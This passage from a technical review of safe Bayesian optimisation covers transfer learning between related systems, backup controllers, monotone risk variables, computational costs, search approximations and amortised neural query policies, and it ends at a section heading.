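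In Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, with ten readings, a fitted lengthscale of about 0.126 and a required probability of 97.7%, the theorem rules out every input more than 0.563 from the data. The two safe regions are more than 0.7 apart, so the far one is excluded. The radius grows slowly with the number of readings and would be about 0.72 with 100, so the theorem alone does not exclude the far region forever. But the bound is a worst case, and Li and colleagues observe that real GP models explore less far than it allows. In the example, further sampling left the estimated safe set almost unchanged.

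The simplest remedy is to start with a safe input in each region, if an expert knows one.

### A more optimistic prior

Raising the prior mean of q makes unexplored inputs look safer. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, a mean of 1 gives distant inputs an 84% chance of being safe, which is below the required 95%. Any mean above 1.645 permits them before the first measurement. As the last column of the table shows, a mean of 2 permits queries in the far interval but also at x = 4, which is unsafe. Li and colleagues dismiss such settings as uninteresting for safe learning, because every input counts as safe until data contradict it.

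*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead judges safety by an upper confidence bound, μ(x) + βσ(x), which lets the search cover separate safe regions. The paper argues that in many applications a fair share of settings is safe even under random search. However, its guarantee that a query is safe with probability α requires Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α. For α = 0.95, β must be at most −1.645, so the bound becomes the usual lower confidence bound. A positive β would admit distant inputs under a prior mean of zero, but it guarantees safety only with a probability below one half.

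### Data from a related system

An engineer may already have data from an earlier machine or a simulator. Li and colleagues use this source system to predict which inputs are safe on the new system, the target. Their main model writes the target's safety function as the source's plus a difference,

q_target(x) = q_source(x) + d(x),

with independent GPs for q_source and d. The covariance between a source value and a target value comes from the kernel of q_source, and the covariance between two target values is the sum of both kernels. The algorithm conditions this joint GP on all the readings and applies the usual safety constraint to the target.

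Suppose plentiful source data show that q_source(6) = 1, and there are no target readings nearby. The predicted target value is also about 1, and its standard deviation is that of d. If this standard deviation is 0.3, x = 6 is safe with a probability of 99.96%, and the algorithm can go straight there without crossing the gap. If it is 0.7, the probability is only 92%, and the algorithm still cannot enter the far interval at a tolerance of 0.05.

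The experiments used three kinds of simulated problem, each with at least two separate safe regions. The source data contained 100 to 250 points, and the algorithms made 50 queries in the one-dimensional problems and 100 in the others. The table shows the average number of safe regions in which each method made at least one query. The flexible transfer model represents both systems as weighted sums of shared functions, and the meta-learning method uses the source data only to set the hyperparameters.

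| Method | Random functions, one input | Random functions, two inputs | Branin function, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, source plus difference | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 |
| Transfer, flexible model | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 |
| Meta-learning | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Target data only | 1 | 1.29 | 1 |

The transfer methods also covered much more of the safe area, while the share of inputs that they wrongly rated as safe stayed small.

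In a test on measurements from two related engines, with 13 inputs and 500 source points, the source-plus-difference model mapped the safe set with far fewer queries than the single-system method, but learned the emissions about equally well. The flexible model was overconfident about safety until its second refit, at 100 queries, after which it improved. Li and colleagues suspect that it had too many hyperparameters for so little data.

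Transfer is dangerous when the source has no gap where the target has one. Suppose q_source(3) = 1, while the target's true value there is −1. If the two systems agree throughout the near interval, where all the target readings lie, the fitted standard deviation of d will be small. If it is 0.3, the model assigns a 99.96% probability to x = 3 being safe, and no data contradict this until the algorithm measures there.

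The simulations provide little evidence about this case because Li and colleagues kept only problems in which every safe region of the target had a safe counterpart in the source, which favours transfer. They also discuss uncorrelated systems, where performance may drop to that of the single-system method if the joint kernel includes that method as a special case. A source that matches the target near the starting data and differs only in the gap is more dangerous, because the early readings make it look trustworthy.

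*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* addresses uncertainty about how strongly the systems are related. It samples many correlation matrices that are plausible given the data, then widens the confidence bounds to cover a set of them with a chosen posterior probability. The new scaling factor is

λ · 2‖**z**‖/τ + γ · max β,

where ‖**z**‖ is the length of the vector of all readings, the maximum is over the matrices in the set, and λ and γ grow with the differences between those matrices. Since λ is at least 1, ten readings of size 1 with τ = 0.1 already push the factor above 63, which is very conservative. The theorem also assumes that one correlation matrix holds over the whole domain. It therefore does not cover two systems that agree in the near interval and disagree in the gap.

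### Sharing data among several systems

When many similar systems are available, the algorithm also has to choose which one to take data from. In the antenna simulations mentioned earlier, Castell Blasco and Bouton start tuning a new antenna with data from another area of the network. Their method, CoSBO, chooses that area by comparing how the areas respond to a different parameter, for which data already exist. To tune the tilt, for example, it finds the area whose response to beamwidth correlates most strongly with the new area's. It then runs the version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints, starting with ten tilt readings from the chosen area.

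The GP has an extra input that records the correlation, set to 1 for the antenna's own readings, so that it gives less weight to borrowed readings. In one example, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all three.

The tests covered 15 simulated networks with ten starting points each. CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven iterations sooner than SafeOpt, which would save a week in a network with daily performance reports. The two methods' results for beamwidth largely overlapped. When the donors were the least correlated areas, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt, which used no borrowed data. The comparisons measured efficiency and did not count unsafe evaluations.

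The main danger may be a donor that correlates well with the new antenna overall but differs at the few settings that are unsafe for the new antenna. The minimum correlation that Castell Blasco and Bouton propose as a future safeguard would not exclude such a donor. In the tests, safety values ran from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.4, and the model had a prior variance of 0.5, a lengthscale of 1 and β = 2. If that lengthscale also applies to the correlation input and the prior mean is zero, data from a donor with a correlation of 0.39 cannot certify any setting as safe by themselves, but a single reading of 0.55 from a donor with a correlation of 0.9 can.

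### A backup controller that recovers in time

In robotics, a bad controller often takes a moment to cause a failure, so another controller may be able to take over. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to test controllers that nobody has certified. Their safe set contains pairs of controller parameters and starting states, and each pair means that this controller keeps the robot safe from this state. The algorithm works in three stages:

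1. It runs SafeOpt on the controller parameters, always from the normal starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states it has a working backup.
3. It tries controllers from anywhere in the parameter space, starting from a state with a known backup. If the robot reaches the border of the states with known backups, a backup takes over.

If a trial in the third stage finishes without intervention, the algorithm adds the trial's controller to the safe set and uses the first two stages to explore the new region around it. The algorithm can retry an interrupted trial later, once it has backups for more states.

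Under assumptions like those of SafeOpt, plus continuous monitoring of the state, the robot satisfies all constraints at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm also finds the global optimum to within a chosen accuracy if the best controller keeps the robot inside the region where backups can be learned. If that controller takes the robot outside this region, the algorithm interrupts it every time and misses the optimum, though the method is still safe.

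Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, and tuned two controller gains. After 20 iterations of the first stage and 100 of the second, the algorithm searched globally. It had to stop most of these global trials early, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole did not fall in any of several complete runs. In two runs, a constrained optimiser without safety guarantees found a similar controller, once after 28 iterations and ten failures and once after 18 iterations and seven failures.

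The third stage deliberately runs controllers that may fail, so it is safe only if the backup can recover in time. Real monitoring is also not continuous. The experiment took 50 readings per second, so a pole falling at 5 radians per second would move 0.1 radians between readings. Baumann and colleagues therefore switched to the backup before the state reached the border. How early to switch depends on how fast the system can move. In some cases no intervention is possible, such as after a patient has received a drug.

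### One variable that always adds risk

Sometimes a single variable, such as the dose of a drug or the speed of a robot, sets how cautious a query is. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, call this variable s and let it range from 0 to 1. They assume that raising s never makes the system safer, and that s = 0 is safe whatever the other inputs x are.

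These assumptions connect regions that would otherwise be separate. Add such a variable to the example:

q(s, x) = 1 − s(1 − cos(πx/3)).

At s = 1, this is the original function with its gap. At x = 3, it equals 1 − 2s, so any s up to 0.5 is safe there. An algorithm can therefore lower s, move across the gap to x = 6, and raise s again.

For each x, their algorithm M-SafeUCB finds the largest s that the confidence bounds certify, or uses s = 0 if they certify none. It then measures at whichever of these points is most uncertain. After T queries, it returns an estimate of the whole safe region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate contains no unsafe input, and every safe input it leaves out satisfies q ≤ ε, with

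ε = 2β √(8Γ/T),

where Γ is the maximum information gain from T readings. For a Gaussian kernel, ε tends to zero as T grows. Unlike SafeOpt's bound, this one does not grow with the number of candidates, but it is still loose. Even with β = 5 and Γ = 10, reaching ε = 0.1 would take 800,000 queries.

The theorem limits the error in q but not the distance to the boundary in s, which also depends on how steeply q falls. If q falls by 2 per unit of s near the boundary, ε = 0.01 means the estimated limit on s is at most 0.005 too low. If q falls by only 0.02 per unit, the estimate could be too low by 0.5, which is half the range.

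In a simulated drug trial with dose as s and the patient's age as x, M-SafeUCB found the boundary almost exactly in 100 queries, none of them unsafe. SafeOpt and a rule that measures the most uncertain safe input found the safe region about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the assumption makes the problem easier than that the new algorithm is better. The tests also used noise-free readings and a constant β.

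*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) extends the approach to problems where f and q are different functions and only q is monotone. Its algorithm, M-SafeOpt, stops expanding wherever a larger s could not lead to a better value of f. The algorithm's average shortfall from the best safe value tends to zero, but the boundary it finds can be far from the true one. It needs an upper limit on how fast f can rise with s and a lower limit on how fast the risk rises. If s = 0 is not always safe, it can start from a known safe set, but then the guarantee covers only points reachable from that set.

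If the assumption that risk always rises with s fails, M-SafeUCB's queries are still safe as long as the confidence bounds hold, because the bounds directly certify each chosen s > 0. But the final estimate may be wrong, because it also includes every smaller s as safe. If the other assumption fails and s = 0 is unsafe for some x, the algorithm may query that point with no evidence from the model that it is safe. In a trial of two drugs, for example, setting one dose to zero does not protect a patient if the other dose is toxic by itself.

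## The cost of refitting and re-solving at every step

Before every query, the methods described so far update their GPs with the latest readings and then search the estimated safe set for the next input. Both steps slow down as readings accumulate, and the search also becomes sharply slower as the number of input dimensions grows. Whether this matters depends on how long each reading takes.

### Counting the operations

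Suppose there are n readings and N inputs in the candidate pool. The posterior formulas contain the inverse of K + τ²I, but programs usually compute a Cholesky factor instead. This is the lower-triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = K + τ²I, and finding it takes about n³/3 additions and multiplications. To get the variance at a candidate x, the program solves Lv(x) = c(x) for the column v(x), which takes about n² operations, and computes

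σ²(x) = k(x, x) − v(x)ᵀv(x).

The mean adds only about 2n operations. Scoring the whole pool therefore takes about Nn² operations per model.

With n = 50 and N = 5,000, one factorisation takes about 42,000 operations and scoring the pool takes 12.5 million, or 300 times as many. But refitting the hyperparameters requires many factorisations, because each trial lengthscale changes the matrix K. The figures in the table are for an optimiser that evaluates the marginal likelihood 100 times. If it also computes the gradient, each evaluation takes roughly three times as much work.

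| Task, for one model and N = 5,000 | Operations | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factorisation | n³/3 | 42,000 | 42 million |
| Refitting, 100 likelihood evaluations | 100n³/3 | 4.2 million | 4.2 billion |
| Scoring the pool | Nn² | 12.5 million | 1.25 billion |

With E likelihood evaluations, refitting takes longer than scoring once n exceeds 3N/E, which is 150 readings in this example. If the program restarts the optimiser from ten points to avoid stopping at a poor local peak, E rises to 1,000 and refitting takes longer than scoring after 15 readings.

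This point comes sooner when each query returns several readings. On the fuel injection system, 250 ramps with five readings each produce 1,250 readings. One factorisation then takes about 650 million operations, 125 times as many as for 250 readings.

To estimate the cost of a whole run, let n grow from 1 to T and add up the steps. The sum of n³ is about T⁴/4 and the sum of n² is about T³/3, so the totals per model are

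refitting: ET⁴/12  and  scoring: NT³/3.

For T = 250, N = 5,000 and E = 100, refitting takes about 33 billion operations and scoring about 26 billion. A laptop that performs ten billion operations a second would finish both in about six seconds, although real programs are slower because they also move data and call functions. Doubling the length of the run multiplies the refitting total by 16 and the scoring total by eight.

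The amount of computation also grows with the number of models. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* considers problems with more than 200 constraints. If each of 200 constraints had its own hyperparameters, scoring 5,000 candidates at n = 50 would take 2.5 billion operations. If they shared one kernel, noise variance and set of measured inputs, they would also share L and the predictive variances. Only the means would differ, and the total would fall to about 110 million operations. However, one lengthscale would then have to suit every constraint.

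### The cost of finding expanders

SafeOpt also has to find the expanders, the safe inputs whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. Under the Lipschitz rule, it compares each safe candidate with each candidate outside the set. If half of the N candidates are safe, this takes N²/4 comparisons, or about 6 million for N = 5,000.

The version without a Lipschitz constant requires much more computation because, for every safe candidate, it adds an imaginary reading to the GP and recalculates the lower bounds outside the safe set. With n = 50 and half of the 5,000 candidates safe, doing this from scratch takes about 16 billion operations for one safety model. Storing the columns v(x) and using the one-reading update formula reduces this to about 600 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this test can add a lot of computation.

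A program can often avoid most of this work because SafeOpt needs only the most uncertain expander. It can test the safe candidates in order of decreasing interval width and stop at the first expander, or once the remaining intervals are narrower than the most uncertain maximiser's. This saves the least work late in a run, when few expanders remain.

### Why the search is hard

The acquisition function usually has several local maxima, and the constraint μ(x) − cσ(x) ≥ 0 can define a region with holes, narrow passages or separate parts. The best query often lies on the edge of this region, and the edge moves after every measurement. A gradient-based optimiser may stop at a poor local maximum or fail to find a permitted input. Many implementations therefore check every point in a grid or random pool.

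A grid grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten values per input give 100 points with two inputs and 10 million with seven. At n = 50, scoring 10 million points takes 25 billion operations per model at every step, and the Lipschitz rule may need 25 trillion comparisons. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) states that SafeOpt's reliance on a grid makes it difficult to apply with more than three inputs.

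Ten values per input may also be too few for the safe set to grow. The 30-flight quadrotor experiment used 100 values for each gain. With ten values, neighbouring points would have been about 1.6 lengthscales apart. In the earlier example with a single reading of 0.8, the farthest permitted query at β = 2 was 0.37 lengthscales away. An algorithm using such a coarse grid could never leave its starting point, even if the whole domain were safe. With seven inputs, 100 values per input would require 10¹⁴ points.

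A random pool of candidates can stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, but its points become sparser. If the initial safe set covers a tenth of the range of each of seven inputs, it contains one ten-millionth of the domain, and a pool of 5,000 uniformly drawn points will almost certainly miss it. The program therefore has to draw extra candidates near points already known to be safe.

A rough search for the next input need not make the queries less safe, because the program can still apply the exact safety test before every measurement. Testing one input takes only about n² operations per safety model. If the search misses a better input, learning is slower. Approximating the safety model is riskier because it changes the test.

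### Updating instead of refactorising

With fixed hyperparameters, a new reading at x\* adds one row and one column to K and leaves the other entries unchanged. The program can keep L and append the row (uᵀ, b), where

Lu = c(x\*)  and  b = √(k(x\*, x\*) + τ² − uᵀu).

This takes about n² operations instead of n³/3. If the program also stores v(x) for every candidate, each column gains one entry,

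(k(x, x\*) − uᵀv(x)) / b,

and the variance at x falls by the square of that entry. In the earlier example with readings at 0 and 0.5, the new entry for x = 0.9 is 0.696. Its square is 0.485, which reduces the variance from 0.560 to 0.075, as the full formula did.

Updating the pool takes about 2nN operations instead of Nn². At n = 50 and N = 5,000, that is 500,000 instead of 12.5 million. Over 250 steps, the total falls from 26 billion to about 300 million. The results are exact apart from rounding errors, so this does not weaken the safety test.

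However, it requires a fixed pool and enough memory for all the columns. After 250 readings, the columns take up about 10 megabytes for 5,000 candidates but 20 gigabytes for 10 million. Changing the lengthscale also makes L and the stored columns useless. Users who already fix the hyperparameters for safety, as Berkenkamp and colleagues advise, get the faster updates without giving up anything more.

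The computation needed to append a row still grows with the square of the number of readings. Kirschner and colleagues say this typically becomes a limiting factor after a few thousand steps.

### Refitting less often

Refitting the hyperparameters every tenth step cuts the fitting work to about a tenth. Refitting each time the number of readings doubles is better, because more of the refits happen early, when the matrices are small and the estimates change most. With 100 likelihood evaluations per refit, this schedule takes at most 0.6 billion operations over 250 readings, compared with 33 billion for refitting at every step. Between refits, the program can use the exact updates described above.

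Refitting less often lets errors in the hyperparameters last longer. If the lengthscale is too short, the safe set grows slowly until the next refit. If it is too long, the algorithm may keep making unsafe queries even though the readings are already inconsistent with the model. In the engine test from the previous section, the flexible transfer model stayed overconfident until its second refit. It would be sensible to also refit whenever a safety reading falls far below its predicted range.

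### Approximating the GP

Sparse GPs summarise the data through the function's values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points. For n readings, fitting one takes on the order of nm² operations instead of n³. With 2,000 readings and 100 inducing points, that is about 20 million operations, compared with 2.7 billion for an exact factorisation. Li and colleagues cite several such approximations, including some designed for data that arrive in batches.

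The approximation can increase or reduce safety. Some of the simplest sparse methods represent the function as a weighted sum of m kernel functions. Far from the inducing points, all of these functions are close to zero, so the predicted variance shrinks towards zero when it should return to the prior variance. This makes the confidence intervals too narrow where there is the least information. Later methods, such as Titsias's 2009 method, restore the prior variance in these regions, but they can still smooth over a narrow dip in q if there are too few inducing points near it. SafeOpt's proof relies on confidence bounds for an exact GP, so it does not automatically cover a sparse one.

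Kirschner and colleagues suggest a simpler way to limit computation by keeping only a fixed number of readings. Discarding a reading increases the variance, which makes the safety test stricter, but it can also raise the mean. In the example from the section on safe sets, a reading of 0.0 at x = 0.5 removed that input from the set. If the program discarded this reading, the model would again give x = 0.5 a 96.6% chance of being safe.

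An exact GP is fast enough for a run of a few hundred single readings that the risks of a sparse model are hard to justify. Sparse models become more attractive for time series, which can produce thousands of readings in a short run.

### Replacing the grid with a swarm

Particle-swarm optimisation searches a continuous space with a group of moving candidates, or particles. At each step, the algorithm adjusts each particle's velocity towards the best input that particle has visited and the best input the whole swarm has found. Duivenvoorden, Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method in 2017 to search for SafeOpt's next query without a grid, looking for expanders along the boundary of the safe set.

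The SafeOpt software library includes a version called SafeOptSwarm, which can run separate swarms to find expanders, maximisers and the best input known so far, with 20 particles in each by default. If each of three swarms makes 100 moves, the search evaluates 6,000 inputs, about as many as a pool of 5,000, whether the input has two dimensions or ten. But the same number of particles covers a larger space less thoroughly, and the swarm may not find the best query. The library's documentation describes the method as a heuristic. SafeOptSwarm does not support a Lipschitz constant or context variables, and its rule for setting particle velocities works well only with a constant prior mean and a kernel that depends only on the difference between inputs.

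SafeOpt takes longer to run as the number of inputs grows. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) measured the time for five updates with two to five inputs, and the computing time of grid-based SafeOpt rose so much that a full comparison was difficult. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used ordinary SafeOpt for two inputs and the swarm version for three and four. The three-input runs took 27 times as long as the two-input runs and the four-input runs took 50 times as long, so the swarm version's time nearly doubled with one more input.

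A better search method also cannot correct an inaccurate GP model. In the 2024 tests, swarm-based SafeOpt made no progress on two standard functions, an ellipsoid and the Rosenbrock function, because the GP could not estimate their shapes accurately.

### Searching one line at a time

LineBO, a method by Kirschner and colleagues, reduces the search to a series of one-dimensional problems. It draws a line through the best input found so far, optimises along that line, and then repeats in a new direction from the best point. The safe version, SafeLineBO, runs SafeOpt on each line. Scoring 100 candidates on a line takes about 250,000 operations at n = 50, however many inputs the system has. The GP still covers the whole domain, so readings from earlier lines inform later ones.

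In a ten-dimensional test without safety constraints, restricting the search to lines made each step about ten times faster than in standard GP-UCB, which ran a local optimiser from 50 starting points. In the tests with constraints, the line methods found better inputs than SafeOpt and SafeOptSwarm with the same number of measurements.

The method can miss an optimum that can be reached safely only by an indirect path. For example, the safe region might be U-shaped, with the run starting at the top of one arm and the optimum at the top of the other. A straight line between them crosses the unsafe gap. To go around it, the method would have to move down the first arm, but if f is lower there, the best point found stays at the top and every new line starts from it. SafeOpt with a grid could expand around the bend. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but expect it to matter less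 when constraint violations are unlikely near the optimum.

Covering a large space with random lines is also slow. Without safety constraints, Kirschner and colleagues prove that after K lines, the error is at most of order K^(−2/(dₑ−1)), plus the accuracy of the line searches. Here dₑ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which f varies. Halving the K-dependent part of this bound takes twice as many lines when dₑ = 3 and 32 times as many when dₑ = 11. Convergence is much faster once the search is close to an optimum. *BOIDS* (2024) proposes a method that learns its directions from the data, and reports that LineBO is not competitive with recent methods for high-dimensional optimisation. It suggests that this may be because LineBO uses random directions and considers few candidates on each line.

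LineBO was nevertheless fast enough for the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which produced 25 X-ray pulses per second. The experimenters averaged ten pulses for each measurement, so a measurement took 0.4 seconds. They wanted each computation to take well under a second, which ruled out full Bayesian optimisation with up to 40 parameters. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, LineBO had reached a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting.

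The safe version kept the pulse energy above a lower limit during its run, but the monitors that detect electron losses were unavailable, so the experiment did not test the method on the loss constraint. Kirschner and colleagues also gave the operators a plot of the model along each line, which can reveal a badly fitted safety model before it causes a violation.

### Recasting SafeOpt as optimisation problems

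*Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) keeps SafeOpt's definitions of expanders and maximisers but replaces the grid with numerical optimisation. The algorithm solves two optimisation problems. The first finds the maximiser with the widest confidence interval. The second finds a safe input x with a wide interval and an input x′ outside the safe set that would become safe after an optimistic reading at x. The algorithm then measures at the maximiser or at x, whichever has the wider interval.

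An expander may not exist, so the second problem uses a penalty in place of the requirement that x′ would become safe, but keeps the constraint that x itself must be safe. If the solution fails the requirement on x′, the algorithm uses the maximiser instead.

Zagorowska and colleagues solved these problems with pattern search, which tests points around the current one and shrinks the spacing when none is better. They compared the method with grid-based SafeOpt on a simulated ball-screw drive with three controller gains, where a lower final cost means better control.

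| Search method | Total time | Iterations | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 10 points | 4 s | 3 | 10.2 |
| Grid of 1,000 points | 14 s | 4 | 7.0 |
| Grid of 2,500 points | 56 s | 5 | 4.3 |
| Pattern search, strict stopping rules | 268 s | 25 | 3.4 |
| Pattern search, loose rules, wide initial spacing | 6 s | 3 | 5.8 |
| Pattern search, loose rules, narrow initial spacing | 17 s | 8 | 3.4 |

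With its best settings, pattern search found a better controller than the largest grid did, in less than a third of the time. But Zagorowska and colleagues chose those settings from nine combinations after seeing the results, and a poor choice made pattern search almost five times slower than the grid. The grid runs also had fewer than ten data points each, so their GP formulas needed little arithmetic. Most of the grid's 56 seconds probably went to the overhead of building auxiliary models for thousands of points.

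The 2022 paper left the effect of the solver on the safety guarantee to future work. In principle, testing the final input exactly for safety preserves this guarantee, as with any other approximate search. The near-optimality guarantee is more fragile, because a local solver can miss an expander that the proof assumes the algorithm will find.

The solver's starting point greatly affected the running time. In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) started each expander search from a pair of nearby points on opposite sides of the safe set's boundary. They sampled 100 to 700 points to find such pairs. On a similar simulation, this reduced the total time from 27 seconds with a fixed starting point to 2–4 seconds.

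Most runs ended with nearly the same controller, but their final safe sets covered anywhere from 0.3% to 76% of the search space. These figures count every input the model certified as safe, including any that were not. The run with the 76% set performed worst. It measured one of the initial safe points again, got the same result because the simulation had no noise, and stopped with a cost of 20 instead of about 5.7. Faster search can therefore find a good controller without reliably mapping the safe region, which would be a serious drawback in safe active learning.

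The 2023 paper also reports a test on an industrial positioning stage, where the method tuned four controller gains. The new search needed a seventh of the computation of exhaustive search, and its tuning gave 30% better tracking than an established safe learning algorithm.

### How long the machine can wait

The same computing time can be negligible on one system and unacceptable on another. The table uses a computing time of 11 seconds per query, about the average time per iteration for the 2,500-point grid. It shows how much of a run this would take up on systems with different measurement times if the machine waited for each computation to finish.

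| System | Time per measurement | Share of the run spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial lasting one hour | 3,600 s | 0.3% |
| Cart-pole test in Stenger and colleagues' tutorial | 30 s | 27% |
| Quadrotor flight | 5 s | 69% |
| Industrial positioning stage | 1.2 s | 90% |
| Free-electron laser | 0.4 s | 96% |

For the one-hour trial, there is little reason to approximate. Even a minute of computing would add less than 2% to the run, and avoiding a single trial would save far more time than a faster algorithm would. The experimenter has time to refit from many starting points and use a fine grid.

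Even when measurements are short, a new method is not always necessary. Berkenkamp and colleagues ran their quadrotor experiments from an ordinary laptop, which took well under a second per iteration, so the flights could continue without interruption. With two inputs and fixed hyperparameters, updating a pool of 5,000 candidates at n = 50 would take about half a millisecond per model, even at one billion operations a second.

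The computer can refit the hyperparameters to the earlier readings while the machine carries out a query. When the new reading arrives, the program only has to add it to the model and search for the next input. The hyperparameters are then one reading out of date, which usually does less harm than refitting only every tenth step.

Refitting and re-solving become too slow when a system with many inputs needs an answer within a fraction of a second, or when the lengthscale must be refitted to thousands of readings between queries. Refitting during a measurement does not help if the refit takes longer than the measurement, and the search for the next query cannot start until the latest safety reading has arrived. For such systems, Li and colleagues move the slow computation to before the run by training a neural network that proposes each query orders of magnitude faster than the conventional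 loop.

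## Replacing the per-step computation with a pretrained policy

Amortisation means doing a large computation once so that many later answers need little computation. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a form in which a neural network is first trained on many example problems. A single evaluation of the trained network, called a forward pass, then replaces an iterative calculation. In safe active learning, a network can replace the slowest part of each step or the whole step.

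### Predicting the hyperparameters

Bitzer, Meister and Zimmer (2023), in *Amortized Inference for Gaussian Process Hyperparameters of Structured Kernels*, replace only the hyperparameter fit. Their network takes a data set and a kernel description and returns the lengthscales, variances and noise level. They trained it on about nine million simulated data sets, each with 10 to 250 readings and one to eight inputs. On seven real data sets, GPs with predicted hyperparameters were about as accurate as GPs with optimised ones. For some kernels, the network was 800 times faster than an optimiser with ten restarts.

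The program still has to build the GP, score the candidates and apply the safety test. Bitzer and colleagues report that their network tends to give wide prediction intervals away from the data. Wide intervals make a safety model more cautious, but the network can still predict a lengthscale that is too long.

### Training on simulated systems

Li and colleagues replace the whole step. Their network, called a policy, takes the readings so far and returns the next input. It never sees a real machine during training, which repeats the following cycle on simulated ones:

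1. Draw hyperparameters at random, then draw a pair of functions f and q from GPs with those hyperparameters.
2. Take a few initial readings near the centre of the domain, keeping only safe ones.
3. Draw a run length between 1 and a maximum T.
4. Let the policy choose that many queries one at a time, with noisy readings of f and q after each.
5. Score the run and adjust the network's weights to raise the average score over many such runs.

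Every input ranges from 0 to 1. In the general setup, the lengthscales are at least 0.2 and average 0.3, and the noise has a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.2.

Drawing f and q is awkward because nobody knows in advance where the policy will query. Sampling each new value conditional on the earlier ones would require a GP calculation at every simulated step. Li and colleagues instead approximate each draw by a sum of 100 random cosine waves, called Fourier features:

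f(x) ≈ √(2/100) Σᵢ ωᵢ cos(aᵢᵀx + bᵢ).

The weights ωᵢ and phases bᵢ are random, and the frequencies aᵢ come from a distribution that depends on the kernel. Shorter lengthscales give higher frequencies. Once the program has drawn these numbers, it can evaluate the function anywhere with a small, fixed amount of computation. The formula is also differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in the network's weights would move each query, alter its reading and change the score of the run.

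The safety function needs a prior mean that makes the centre of the domain safe, since experts usually supply starting data from the middle of a safe region. With D inputs, the mean is

μ(x) = 2.26 [sech(r) − 0.47], with r = (1/D) Σ w_d u_d².

Here u is the position relative to the centre, after a random rotation, and sech is a bell-shaped function that falls from 1 at r = 0 towards zero. The mean is therefore about 1.2 at the centre and approaches −1.1 far away. Depending on the random widths w_d, the mean is positive over anything from a tenth of the domain to all of it. A GP draw with a standard deviation of about 0.7 then gives each safe region an irregular shape.

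The policy also receives the number of queries left, because a good plan depends on the budget. For example, with two queries to place between 0 and 1, choosing 1/3 and 2/3 may be better than starting at 1/2. Training on runs of random length allows one policy to work for any budget up to T.

The network has one encoder for the pairs (x, y) and another for the pairs (x, z). Each encoder turns every reading into a vector, relates the vectors to one another through two transformer layers, and sums the results, so the order of the readings doesn't matter. A final block combines the two sums with the remaining budget and outputs a point in the domain. The network does not take the tolerance γ as an input.

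### From a constraint to a penalty

The conventional algorithm maximises an acquisition function a(x) subject to p(x) ≤ γ, where p(x) is the predicted probability that the safety reading at x is negative. Gradient training needs a single score instead. Li and colleagues start by writing the constraint as log p(x) ≤ log γ and forming the Lagrangian

a(x) − λ [log p(x) − log γ],

which rewards an input for satisfying the constraint by a wide margin. A solver would normally have to find the multiplier λ as well. They fix it at 1, on the grounds that the score then corresponds to a joint likelihood of the reading y and an unsafe result. The term log γ is now a constant, and dropping it leaves a(x) − log p(x).

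This score no longer contains the tolerance, and it grows without limit as p(x) approaches zero. Clamping the probability at γ solves both problems:

a(x) − log max(γ, p(x)).

If a(x) is the entropy of the next reading, it equals log s(x) plus a constant, where s(x) is the reading's predicted standard deviation. Maximising the clamped score is then the same as maximising s(x) / max(γ, p(x)). The table compares four invented candidates at γ = 0.05.

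| Candidate | s | p | s/p, no clamp | s/max(0.05, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep inside the safe region | 0.2 | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Near the edge | 0.5 | 0.04 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Just beyond the edge | 0.7 | 0.10 | 7 | 7 |
| Far outside | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |

The hard constraint permits the first two candidates and selects the second, which also has the highest clamped score. The clamp removes the reward for extra safety once the risk is below 5%. Without it, the first candidate scores highest by a factor of 1,600, although it would be the least informative about f.

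Above a 5% risk, the score trades risk against information. An input with a 10% risk is chosen if its predicted standard deviation is more than twice that of the best permitted input. Even an input that is certain to be unsafe can be chosen if its standard deviation is more than 20 times as large. That could happen late in a run with little noise, when f is already well known throughout the safe region.

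For a simulated run of T′ queries after n₀ initial readings, the complete score is

[ −log p(y₁, …, y_T′ | initial data) − Σₜ log max(γ, pₜ(xₜ)) ] / (n₀ + T′),

where pₜ uses only the safety readings taken before query t. The first term is large when the readings are hard to predict from one another, and on average it equals their joint entropy. Dividing by the number of readings keeps long runs from dominating the average. The program computes pₜ from a GP with the same hyperparameters that generated q, so the penalty during training relies on the correct kernel.

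Two ablation tests support this design. Setting γ to zero, with a floor of 10⁻⁵ to keep the logarithm finite, made the queries safer but the resulting models of f less accurate. Replacing the clamped penalty with a reward of log(1 − p), the log probability of being safe, made the policy less safe. This is probably because raising the risk from 5% to 50% lowers that reward by only 0.64 but increases the clamped penalty by 2.3.

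Li and colleagues also tried replacing the hard constraint in an ordinary GP loop with the clamped score, and saw no obvious difference in the results. The replacement would simplify the search for the next query, but it also turns a strict limit on the predicted risk into a soft one.

### Results on five tasks

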